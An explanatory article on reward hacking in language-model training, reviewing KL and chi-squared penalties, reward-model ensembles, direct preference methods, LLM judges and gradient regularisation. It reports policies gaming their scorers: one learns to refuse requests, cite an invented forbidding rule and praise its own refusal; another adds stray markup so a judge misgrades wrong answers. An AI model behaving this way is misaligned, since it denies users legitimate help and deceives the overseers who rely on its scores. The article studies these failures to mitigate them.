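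The square root is the most the policy could have gained from the part of the proxy unrelated to the true reward. With a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, it equals 0.6. A proxy gain of 0.9 standard deviations then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. A proxy gain of 0.5 does not guarantee any true gain, although the policy may still have improved. The theorem suggests subtracting $\sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ from the proxy reward, so a better-correlated proxy needs a weaker penalty. A later paper, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), builds on the same definition.

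The guarantee also limits how much training can increase good behaviour that was rare in the reference model. A KL-penalised optimum can multiply a response's probability by up to about $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the range of the reward. Huang and colleagues show that adding a chi-squared term of the same weight lowers this factor to about $1+R/\beta$. At $\beta=0.03$, the exploit could then rise from one in a million responses to at most about 18 in a million, compared with 94.5% under the KL penalty alone. A correct proof that the reference model finds once in a million attempts would have the same limit. Chi-squared divergence is therefore better suited to a scorer that cannot be trusted on unfamiliar text than to an answer checker.

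Huang and colleagues modify Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. DPO aims for the KL-penalised optimum, and its loss contains $\log z$, where $z=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. Their variant, χPO, replaces $\log z$ with $z+\log z$, which amounts to penalising both the KL and χ² divergences.

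Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four possible responses. The safe one has a reference probability of one half and a true reward of 0.5. Two rare ones have probability $1/2n$ each, where $n$ is the number of comparisons in the data, and true rewards of 1 and 0. The data may well contain neither, in which case the learned reward can swap their values. The fourth response has a true reward of 0 and the remaining probability. If the learned reward does swap the rare responses, then for $n=100$ and $\beta=0.1$ the KL-penalised optimum gives the worthless one 60% of the output. Its average true reward is 0.20, below the reference model's 0.255. With χPO's penalty, that response gets 3% and the average is 0.47. Raising $\beta$ to 0.2 increases the KL policy's average to 0.42, but Huang and colleagues are concerned with larger $n$. They show that with more data χPO approaches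 the safe response's reward exponentially faster than the KL method, even when each uses its best $\beta$.

Their general theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy $\pi'$. If $\beta$ is chosen for that comparison, the bound on the shortfall in true reward is proportional to $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C=1+2D_{\chi^2}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ measures how poorly the data cover $\pi'$. For KL-based methods, the corresponding bounds depend on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent, including policies no one would want. The theorem's bound includes a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the reward, so it shows how the shortfall scales but gives little indication of its size.

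Laidlaw and colleagues tested chi-squared regularisation in five environments, including language-model training with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. They tried penalising differences in *actions*, meaning the choices two policies make in the same situation, and differences in the *occupancy measure*, which also reflects the situations the policies end up in. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that answers once. The table gives each method's median true reward over five runs, at its best penalty weight, for the language model and a simulated insulin pump.

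| Penalty | Language model | Insulin pump (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no training | 16.37 | −72.6 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL, actions | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared, actions | 16.94 | −74.8 |
| KL, occupancy | same as actions | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared, occupancy | same as actions | −47.6 |

For the language model, having some penalty mattered far more than which one. Chi-squared led KL by 0.13, but the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27. Choosing the best weight for each method also requires the true reward, which a developer normally lacks. The chi-squared runs varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07, and chi-squared tended to work over a wider range of weights.

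For the insulin pump, switching to the occupancy measure produced the larger gain. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in such environments. They expect the difference to matter for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

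## What happened when models were trained against learned reward models?

Theory gives an upper bound on how much a scorer's errors can inflate the reward, but measuring the actual inflation requires an experiment. The standard design, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a large gold reward model and smaller proxies trained on its labels.

### The gold-and-proxy experiment

The policies came from OpenAI's GPT-3 series, and most had 1.2 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on human demonstrations, a policy wrote pairs of responses to a wide range of instructions. The gold model scored both responses, and the higher-scoring one was always labelled as preferred. The researchers held out 10% of the 100,000 comparisons for validation and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised against each proxy, using best-of-*n* sampling or PPO with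 no KL penalty. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of 1.

One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 sampling returned "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a muddled sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. At best-of-30,000 the answer was a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55. Results for single questions are erratic, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

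### Two curves and their peaks

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. (They are α and β in the paper, but β is the penalty weight here.) Roughly, $a$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $b$ sets how fast the gains erode.

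The best-of-*n* curve is a parabola. It peaks at $d=a/2b$ with a gold reward of $a^2/4b$, and returns to zero at twice that $d$, or four times the KL divergence. For the RL curve, setting the derivative $a-b-b\log d$ to zero gives

$$d^*=e^{a/b-1},\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*)=b\,d^*.$$

The RL curve returns to zero when $\log d=a/b$, so at $e\approx2.72$ times $d^*$.

The paper shows its fitted coefficients only in plots, so the values here are illustrative. With $a=0.6$ and $b=0.2$, the RL curve looks like this:

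| KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 25 | 5 | 1.39 |
| 54.6 (peak) | 7.39 | 1.48 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.39 |
| 225 | 15 | 0.88 |
| 403 | 20.1 | 0 |

The curve is flat near the top, so stopping at 25 or 100 nats loses only about 6% of the peak reward, but the losses are large further out. In the unpenalised runs, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew in proportion to the steps. If that pattern holds, a run that peaks after 1,000 steps returns to its starting quality after about 2,700, regardless of the coefficients.

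The location of the peak is very sensitive to $b$. In the RL experiments, $a$ was nearly the same for proxies of all sizes, while $b$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Lowering $b$ by a tenth in the example, from 0.2 to 0.18, moves the peak from 55 to 106 nats and raises it from 1.48 to 1.86. A KL budget set for an old reward model could therefore be far off after a modest change to that model.

The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000, about 10 nats. The RL formula is less reliable because its slope is infinite at $d=0$, so it can't be right near the start of training, although the alternatives the researchers tried fitted worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward under either method.

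### What affects the curves

Divergence isn't comparable between PPO and best-of-*n*. PPO needed far more of it to reach the same amount of optimisation or overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues note that some changes to a policy raise the divergence without affecting the proxy or the gold reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour greatly. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the methods looked much more alike, though PPO reached a higher peak.

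A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher gold reward. But its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was almost the same. This is weak evidence of a general rule because only two policy sizes were compared.

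More preference data helped only if it was new. Proxy reward models of every size barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons left the gold reward unchanged, while training once on 8,000 different ones raised it substantially.

Random noise in the proxy can't explain why the gold reward eventually falls. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with a quarter of the gold reward's variance. The gold reward would then rise, on average, by 80% of any gain in proxy reward, however far the optimisation went. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data.

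If so, retraining the proxy on the policy's newer responses should help. Suppose that training covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, and that the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up. The RL formula then predicts an extra gold reward of $b\,d\log k$. In the example, two rounds instead of one would raise the gold reward at $d=7.39$ from 1.48 to 2.50. The prediction must fail for large $k$, because each round then covers a distance too close to zero for the formula to hold. Resetting the reference model alone, by contrast, permits more drift but doesn't correct the reward model.

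### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty at several weights, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence, the penalised runs had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalised run but the same gold reward.

The researchers compare the KL penalty to early stopping because its weight determines where a run ends on the curve of gold reward against KL divergence, but doesn't raise the curve. Without a penalty, the policy keeps diverging after gold reward peaks. A penalised policy's divergence levels off once moving further would add less proxy reward than penalty. If that happens at 25 nats, the gold reward is the same as in an unpenalised run stopped at 25 nats.

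The penalty probably raised the proxy reward by discouraging changes that increased divergence without improving the score, so that more of the policy's movement went into raising the score. Since the gold reward didn't rise with it, the extra proxy reward seems to have come from the proxy's errors.

A penalty can still make a large difference to the final model. In the language-model experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues described earlier, policies trained with a well-chosen KL penalty ended with a far higher true reward than those trained without one. That fits the early-stopping account, because an unpenalised run may end far past its peak. The penalty also makes the exact stopping time less important, but a developer still needs some gold measurement to choose the penalty's weight, as they would to choose a stopping point.

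Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's default settings. PPO's built-in limit on each policy update seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, and they don't know why.

Their other cautions apply to the whole design. They ran almost all their experiments in one environment, though they saw similar curves in a second, where models answer questions using web pages. The proxy and gold models may share errors that a reward model and a person would not, so the gold model could miss some exploitation. The design also leaves out the errors of human raters, who sometimes prefer a response that only looks right. The policies were too weak to manipulate the proxy strategically, and the curves may not hold for models that can. Researchers have since repeated the test of the penalty with language-model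 judges.

### Combining a penalty with several reward models

If a penalty only selects a point on the curve, raising the curve requires a better score. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tried to get a better score from an *ensemble*, a set of reward models that score the same response. They used open models, with 1.4 billion parameters for the policy, 7 million to 1.3 billion for the proxies and 7 billion for the gold model. In some experiments, they reversed a quarter of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. Their single-proxy runs reproduced the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues had found.

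Each ensemble had five proxies, trained on the same data from different random seeds. The researchers combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score (*worst-case optimisation*), or the mean minus a multiple of the variance (*uncertainty-weighted optimisation*).

Suppose all five proxies score an honest answer at 0.8. Four of them score an exploitative answer at 0.6, and the fifth, which has a flaw, scores it at 2.0. The exploitative answer has the higher mean, 0.88. Its lowest score is 0.6, and its mean minus half the variance is 0.72. The honest answer gets 0.8 on both of these conservative measures, so it ranks higher under either one.

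With best-of-*n* sampling up to *n* = 12,500, the ensembles raised the final gold reward over that of a single proxy by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The two conservative rules showed no overoptimisation, but taking the mean did when the labels were noisy.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO, where the conservative rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed the rest without notably lowering gold reward, and the result held when the researchers extended training from 3,000 steps to 10,000. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2 and ended with a clearly lower gold reward.

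This qualifies the 2022 finding but does not contradict it. The ensemble changes the relationship between divergence and gold reward, so a much weaker penalty is enough to keep the policy from diverging far enough for quality to fall. The value of a KL penalty therefore depends on the proxy it is used with, and a penalty that prevents damage with one proxy may be far too strict with another.

Choosing the proxy with the lowest validation loss does not reliably prevent overoptimisation. In the best-of-*n* experiments, the proxy with the highest validation loss was not overoptimised, while some with lower losses were. This result counts against relying on Gao and colleagues' earlier, weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss resist optimisation equally well.

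Ensembles only help with errors their members disagree on. The five proxies shared a pretrained model and a dataset, and differed only in the initial values of their scoring layer and the order of the data. If the labels favour long answers, all five will probably learn to favour them, and neither the lowest score nor the variance will show the problem.

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) also criticises ensembles for the extra memory and computation they need. One design that needs less of both puts several scoring layers on a single shared network. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy with three such layers reached about the same gold reward as three separate proxies. However, sharing the network may make the scores more alike, and an ensemble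 works only because its scores differ.

### When the constraint is inside the loss

Direct preference methods such as DPO have no separate reward model to exploit, and the reference model is part of their loss. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether they overoptimise anyway. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, define the margin

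$$m=\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right).$$

DPO minimises $\log(1+e^{-m})$, averaged over the dataset. The researchers also tested IPO, which minimises $(m-1)^2$, and SLiC, which minimises $\max(0,1-m)$.

They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, with seven values of $\beta$. Instead of a gold reward, they used the *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. This measure also relied on a language-model judge, but the policies never trained against it.

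With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as divergence increased. Under weak constraints, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs performed best after a quarter of the data. The decline began before any example was repeated, so repetition can't be the cause. The smallest model diverged furthest and declined almost at once. IPO stayed closer to the reference model at the same $\beta$, and its largest model declined little or not at all.

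The RL formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a parabola in KL divergence. But their best-of-*n* formula, a parabola in $d$ (the square root of KL divergence), fitted about as well. The experiment therefore supports win rates that rise and then fall as $d$ increases, but it can't distinguish between the two formulas.

The built-in constraint doesn't prevent the decline because DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.31 at $m=1$ to 0.007 at $m=5$. If each pair has a single label, widening the margin lowers the loss at any positive $\beta$. IPO's loss is lowest at $m=1$, which may explain why it diverged less.

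DPO's loss also depends only on responses in the dataset. Suppose there are three responses, and the reference model gives A and B the same probability. The data contain one comparison that prefers A to B and one that prefers B to A, but nothing about C. The loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. A policy with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 therefore has the same loss as one with 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, which almost always produces C. PPO would sample C from the second policy, score it and apply the KL penalty to it.

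Rafailov and colleagues observed this in a toy experiment with a small network and a single preference. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data and lowered the probability of the sequences in the preference pair. So $\beta$ constrains the model less in a direct preference method than in penalised reinforcement learning, even though both have the same optimum in theory.

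For DPO and SLiC, the win rate had little relation to the loss or to how accurately the policy's implied rewards ranked the pairs, so these usual training statistics were of little use for detecting overoptimisation. Overoptimisation persisted after a correction for response length, so the models exploited other features too.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how their coefficients depend on the amount of preference data. In 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their theoretical bound, described earlier, allows the gain in true reward to grow with the square root of the KL budget or of $\log M$, whichever is smaller, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. When the KL budget is large enough, the best achievable gold reward should therefore grow with $\sqrt{\log M}$.

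To test this, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter policy wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300,000 pairwise comparisons. The researchers trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 of these, then applied best-of-*n* sampling to 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 responses each, a KL divergence of about 8 nats from the original policy. For each amount of training data, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any *n*.

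For the smallest proxy with clean labels, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for a line in $\sqrt M$ and 57% for a line in $M$. Across all three proxies with clean labels, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ line explained 97% to 99%. When the researchers drew the labels at random according to the difference in gold reward, which reversed about a third of them, it explained about 95% to 96% for the two smaller proxies.

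The square root is less certain than the logarithm. For the smallest proxy, a line in $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variance with clean labels and fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ with noisy ones, but the difference between the two forms was not statistically significant in either case. With clean labels, the two larger proxies favoured the square root. Returns diminish steeply under both forms, but the choice matters for extrapolation. Repeating the rise in the peak between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 150 million comparisons if the peak follows $\log M$, and about 1.2 billion if it follows $\sqrt{\log M}$.

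In the older curves, the location of the peak depends on the proxy and has to be found by experiment. The new law relates the peak's height to the data used to train the proxy, which is consistent with the earlier advice to raise the KL budget with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A fixed budget would waste useful information from a large dataset and risk overoptimisation with a small one. The fits test only the peak's height, so they support this advice only indirectly. The law gives a ceiling on the gain but doesn't predict how fast quality falls once a policy passes the peak.

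Aouad and colleagues used best-of-*n* and an approximation of the KL-penalised optimum, obtained by reweighting the reference model's responses, and found nearly the same fits for both. They did not train any policies by reinforcement learning. PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same result, so a budget in nats from these experiments can't be applied directly to a PPO or GRPO run. The law is even harder to apply to a general-purpose language model used as a judge, because there is usually no count of task-specific comparisons to use as $M$.

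## Does a KL penalty stop a model from exploiting a language-model judge?

A KL penalty can delay a policy's exploitation of a language-model judge, but two experiments from 2026 that test the penalty directly don't show that it reliably prevents exploitation. In the first, the policy exploited its judge at every penalty weight the researchers tried. In the second, a penalty kept one policy from collapsing but made little difference to a smaller one.

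### A sweep of penalty weights

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the gold-and-proxy design to judges. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models on about 164,000 of these scores to serve as training judges. They then trained policies with GRPO on open-ended instructions for up to 1,200 steps.

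The first group of judges gave marks without reasoning first. Most policies eventually earned the maximum of 9 from these judges, while their marks from the gold judge rose and then fell sharply. With larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, the gold judge's marks peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell.

These runs had no KL penalty. The researchers tested whether one would help by comparing penalty coefficients of $\beta=0$, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, using the 14-billion-parameter judge and a Llama-3.1-8B policy. They report similar exploitation at all five values, which they note agrees with the 2022 finding by Gao and colleagues that the penalty didn't improve the gold reward.

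Their account says that policies earned high marks from the training judge when $\beta$ was *larger* than 0.01. This is puzzling, because a stronger penalty should make high marks harder to reach, and most of the policies trained without a penalty reached the maximum. The inequality may be reversed. If so, the stronger penalties kept the training judge's marks down but still failed to protect the gold marks. The main conclusion is the same on either reading.

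The sweep covers only one policy and one judge, and the results include the two judges' scores for each $\beta$ but not the KL divergence. So we can't tell whether the policy exploited the judge while staying close to the reference model, or whether even $\beta=0.1$ barely constrained it.

### When the gold judge is fooled too

The second group of judges reasoned before giving a mark. They first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, and then reinforcement learning rewarded them for matching its marks. Policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions scored well with the gold judge. Their marks rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

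Liu and colleagues read the responses of the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge and found that it had learned to refuse users' requests, cite an invented rule that forbade them, and add a favourable assessment of its refusal. It did this consistently across the 100 examples they inspected, even though its results look like success on a graph of proxy and gold reward.

The gold judge already had instructions to give very poor marks to text written to win a high score. The researchers added rules aimed at this particular pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it. On Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares pairs of responses, the same policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's o3, a far more capable model. It scored 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared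 pairs of responses, used similar means to score 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts.

Gao and colleagues had warned that the proxy and gold scorers might share errors, and here the two scorers did. A rising gold reward is therefore weak evidence of quality when the gold scorer is a language model.

Agreement with the gold judge on ordinary responses doesn't explain why the two kinds of judge led to such different results. The agreement figures below are Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, multiplied by 100.

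| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold marks late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a list of criteria written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | Rose, through deception |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | Rose |

Unlike the other judges, those in the last two rows imitated the gold judge's reasoning. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that detailed supervision of the reasoning makes a training judge more effective. A less favourable interpretation is that a judge trained this way also copies the gold judge's mistakes, so answers that fool it also fool the gold judge. This must be at least part of the explanation, since the Llama policy got its high marks from useless refusals.

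The runs with reasoning judges had no KL penalty, so nobody knows whether one would have prevented the deception. A chat model already refuses some requests, so refusing more often would by itself add little KL divergence. The invented rules and self-assessments would probably add more.

### A penalty that partly worked

The more favourable result comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Qwen2.5 policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The judge was an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. It received the problem, the correct solution and the policy's response, and rated correctness from 1 to 5. They rescaled this rating to a range of 0 to 2 and added separate formatting rewards. For the gold measure, they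 checked the final answers against the known ones without using a language model.

Without any restriction, the judge's ratings of the 0.5-billion-parameter policy climbed steeply, while the policy's accuracy on test problems peaked early and then fell. The policy had learned to add stray markup that made the judge misgrade its answers, even though the judge was given the correct solution. The ratings stayed more plausible with a KL penalty of $\beta=0.05$, and also with gradient regularisation, a restriction that doesn't use a reference model.

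The final accuracies are less clear-cut than the curves. The table also includes runs in which a program checked the answers during training.

| Restriction | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge | 0.5B, answer checker | 1.5B, answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

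The larger policy scored 55.5% with the KL penalty and failed almost completely without it, though this was a single run. For the smaller policy, the penalty raised average accuracy over three runs by only 3.5 points. That difference could easily be chance, since the standard deviation between runs was 3.8 points without the penalty and 1.7 with it.

The penalty didn't make up for a poor judge either. With the same $\beta$, the smaller policy reached 44.2% when a program checked its answers and 24.2% when the judge did. The gap for the larger policy was 17 points. Some of this loss may come from random errors by the judge, which slow learning even if the policy doesn't exploit them.

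Ackermann and colleagues didn't tune $\beta$ for these runs, so a better-chosen penalty might have done more. They didn't tune the strength of gradient regularisation either, but they tried two learning rates for it, and the higher one helped. They report this comparison of learning rates for the runs with no restriction too, but not for those with a KL penalty. The advantage of gradient regularisation over KL may therefore be smaller than it appears in the table.

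### Gradient regularisation

Gradient regularisation penalises a steep objective instead of a large distance. The gradient is the direction in which changing the weights alters the loss fastest, and its length measures how steep the loss is at that point. If $L$ is the loss (here the negative of the average reward) and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty, the method minimises

$$L(\theta)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2.$$

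Suppose two policies are equally close to different reward peaks, one curved 100 times as sharply as the other. The gradient near the sharper peak is 100 times as large, so the penalty there is 10,000 times as large. Training therefore tends to settle on broad peaks, where small changes in the weights hardly affect the reward.

Computing the penalty's own gradient exactly would be expensive, so the researchers approximate it. The program computes the gradient $g$, moves the weights a tiny distance $\varepsilon g$, and computes a second gradient $g'$ there from the same responses. It then restores the weights and updates them with

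$$g+\gamma\,\frac{g'-g}{\varepsilon}.$$

In the mathematics runs, $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ were both 0.001, so the formula reduces to $g'$, the gradient from a nearby point with slightly lower reward. An older method, sharpness-aware minimisation, is based on the same idea. In one set of runs, the extra calculation raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the responses takes 7.4 seconds.

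This could be expected to help against exploitation because narrow peaks in the reward may be where the judge is wrong. Suppose the judge gives a wrong answer a score of 1 and a nearly identical wrong answer with stray markup a 5. If true quality changes only gradually between similar responses, at least one of those scores must be wrong. A policy on a narrow peak is more likely to produce such pairs.

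Ackermann and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the scorer's error. Let $P$ be the probability that two of the policy's responses are very similar and yet differ in score by more than $K$, and let $d$ be the most that their true rewards could differ. The scorer's average loss when predicting which of two responses is better then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

$$2\,\big(s(K)-s(d)\big)^2P,$$

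where $s(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. If $K$ is 2, $d$ is 0.5 and a tenth of pairs are of this kind, the excess is at least 0.013 nats. A flatter optimum lowers $P$ and with it this minimum. However, the scorer can have other errors that the bound doesn't cover.

The researchers acknowledge several limits to the argument. The proof assumes continuous outputs with random noise of a fixed size, whereas a language model chooses separate tokens. It also needs a measure of how similar two responses are, which is hard to define for text. In mathematics, changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong, so true quality may not change gradually. A scorer may also be wrong over a broad region. Gradient regularisation could then favour the error, and a small gradient would be falsely reassuring. The researchers didn't see this problem in their experiments.

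A judge's bias towards length seems likely to be a broad error, because an answer stays long however the policy rewords it. The error that let refusals fool gpt-oss-120b may also be broad, since the refusals worked under several versions of the judge's instructions and also fooled GPT-4.1. Nobody has tested gradient regularisation on either error.

Unlike the KL penalty, gradient regularisation doesn't change which policy is best according to the judge. The gradient is zero at the top of a peak, whether the peak is sharp or flat, so the penalty there is zero too. Gradient regularisation only changes which peak training is likely to find, and a perfect optimiser would exploit the judge just as much with it as without it.

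In the run without a restriction, the gradient norm grew as the policy began to exploit the judge. In a separate comparison using trained reward models, gradient regularisation outperformed a tuned KL penalty for all three sizes of policy. With GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge, responses from the policies trained with gradient regularisation beat reference answers in 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% of cases, against 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% with the KL penalty. The margin was below 2 percentage points for the two smaller policies.

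### A second look at reference resets

The same paper complicates the earlier account of reference resets, in which $m$ rounds at a given $\beta$ are equivalent to one round at $\beta/m$.

Ackermann and colleagues tested this by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, with a learned reward model as the proxy and a larger one as gold. After 1,200 steps, a run with resets at $\beta=0.3$ had about the same proxy reward as one without resets at $\beta=0.06$, as the theory predicts, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. No fixed $\beta$ without resets matched it, and a schedule that lowered $\beta$ round by round closed only part of the gap.

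The improvement held for three of the four models they tried. The gold model preferred the policy's summary to the reference summary this often:

| Model | Fixed reference model | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

In their explanation, resets work by indirectly regularising the gradient. After each reset, the reward climbs and the gradient becomes larger. Once the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks and the reward model becomes more accurate on the policy's current responses, so the next round starts with more reliable scores. This requires each round to continue well after the reward has stopped rising, so the method takes a lot of compute.

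The two explanations are compatible, because the optimum is only where training would end if it converged, while the results of these runs depend on the path training took. The researchers didn't try resetting the reference model when training against a language-model judge, where a reset could still build an exploit into the reference model.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The experiments with judges differ in almost every respect that might matter.

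| | Liu and colleagues, sweep of $\beta$ | Ackermann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Open-ended instructions | School mathematics |
| Policy | 8B | 0.5B and 1.5B |
| Judge | 14B, fine-tuned for judging | 1.5B, not fine-tuned |
| Judge sees a correct solution | No | Yes |
| KL penalty | 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Advantage divided by standard deviation | Yes | No |
| Gold measure | gpt-oss-120b | Check of the final answer |

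A flaw in the gold measure is the least likely explanation. A language-model judge can be fooled, but the deception that Liu and colleagues found inflated the judge's marks, whereas the gold marks fell in the sweep of $\beta$. An exploit could have raised the training judge's marks and unfairly lowered the gold judge's, but a real loss of quality is much more likely.

Showing the judge the correct solution isn't enough to prevent exploitation, because both of Ackermann and colleagues' policies did badly without a restriction. But it may make a penalty more effective, since the judge can catch many wrong answers by comparing them with the solution, and fewer exploits should work. A policy can also earn full marks on a mathematics problem by answering correctly, and confusing the judge then can't raise its score. On an open-ended request, an 8-billion-parameter model may be unable to write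 a response that deserves 9, so it can earn the remaining marks only through the judge's errors.

Both experiments included $\beta = 0.05$, so the nominal value of $\beta$ can't explain the disagreement, but the effective value might. Ackermann and colleagues use Dr. GRPO, which leaves rewards in their original units, so the penalty per nat of divergence is 0.05 on a rating that runs from 0 to 2, or 2.5% of the scale. Liu and colleagues use GRPO, where the penalty per nat is $\beta\sigma$ in the judge's marks and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the marks in a group. They don't report $\sigma$, so any values of $\sigma$ here are only examples.

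| Experiment | $\beta$ | $\sigma$ | Cost of one nat, as a share of the judge's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackermann and colleagues | 0.05 | not used | 2.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.05 | 1 mark | 0.56% |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.1 | 1 mark | 1.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.1 | 0.1 marks | 0.11% |

At the same $\beta$ of 0.05, Liu and colleagues' penalty could reach 2.5% only if half the responses in a group scored 0 and half scored 9. It would also have weakened during training, as the policy's scores clustered near the maximum. Their strongest penalty may therefore have been much weaker than the only one Ackermann and colleagues tried.

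But even the stronger of these penalties looks too weak to rule out exploitation in the long run. An exploit that raises a wrong answer from the lowest rating to the highest gains 2 units of reward, which at $\beta=0.05$ would offset the penalty for 40 nats of divergence. By the earlier calculation, a habit found in one response in a million needs only 13.8 nats to take over completely. An exploit that gained a quarter as much would offset the penalty for 10 nats, and would still be worthwhile if it occurred in more than about one response in 22,000. The training code also put the penalty in the loss, in the form that only mildly resists the growth of rare habits.

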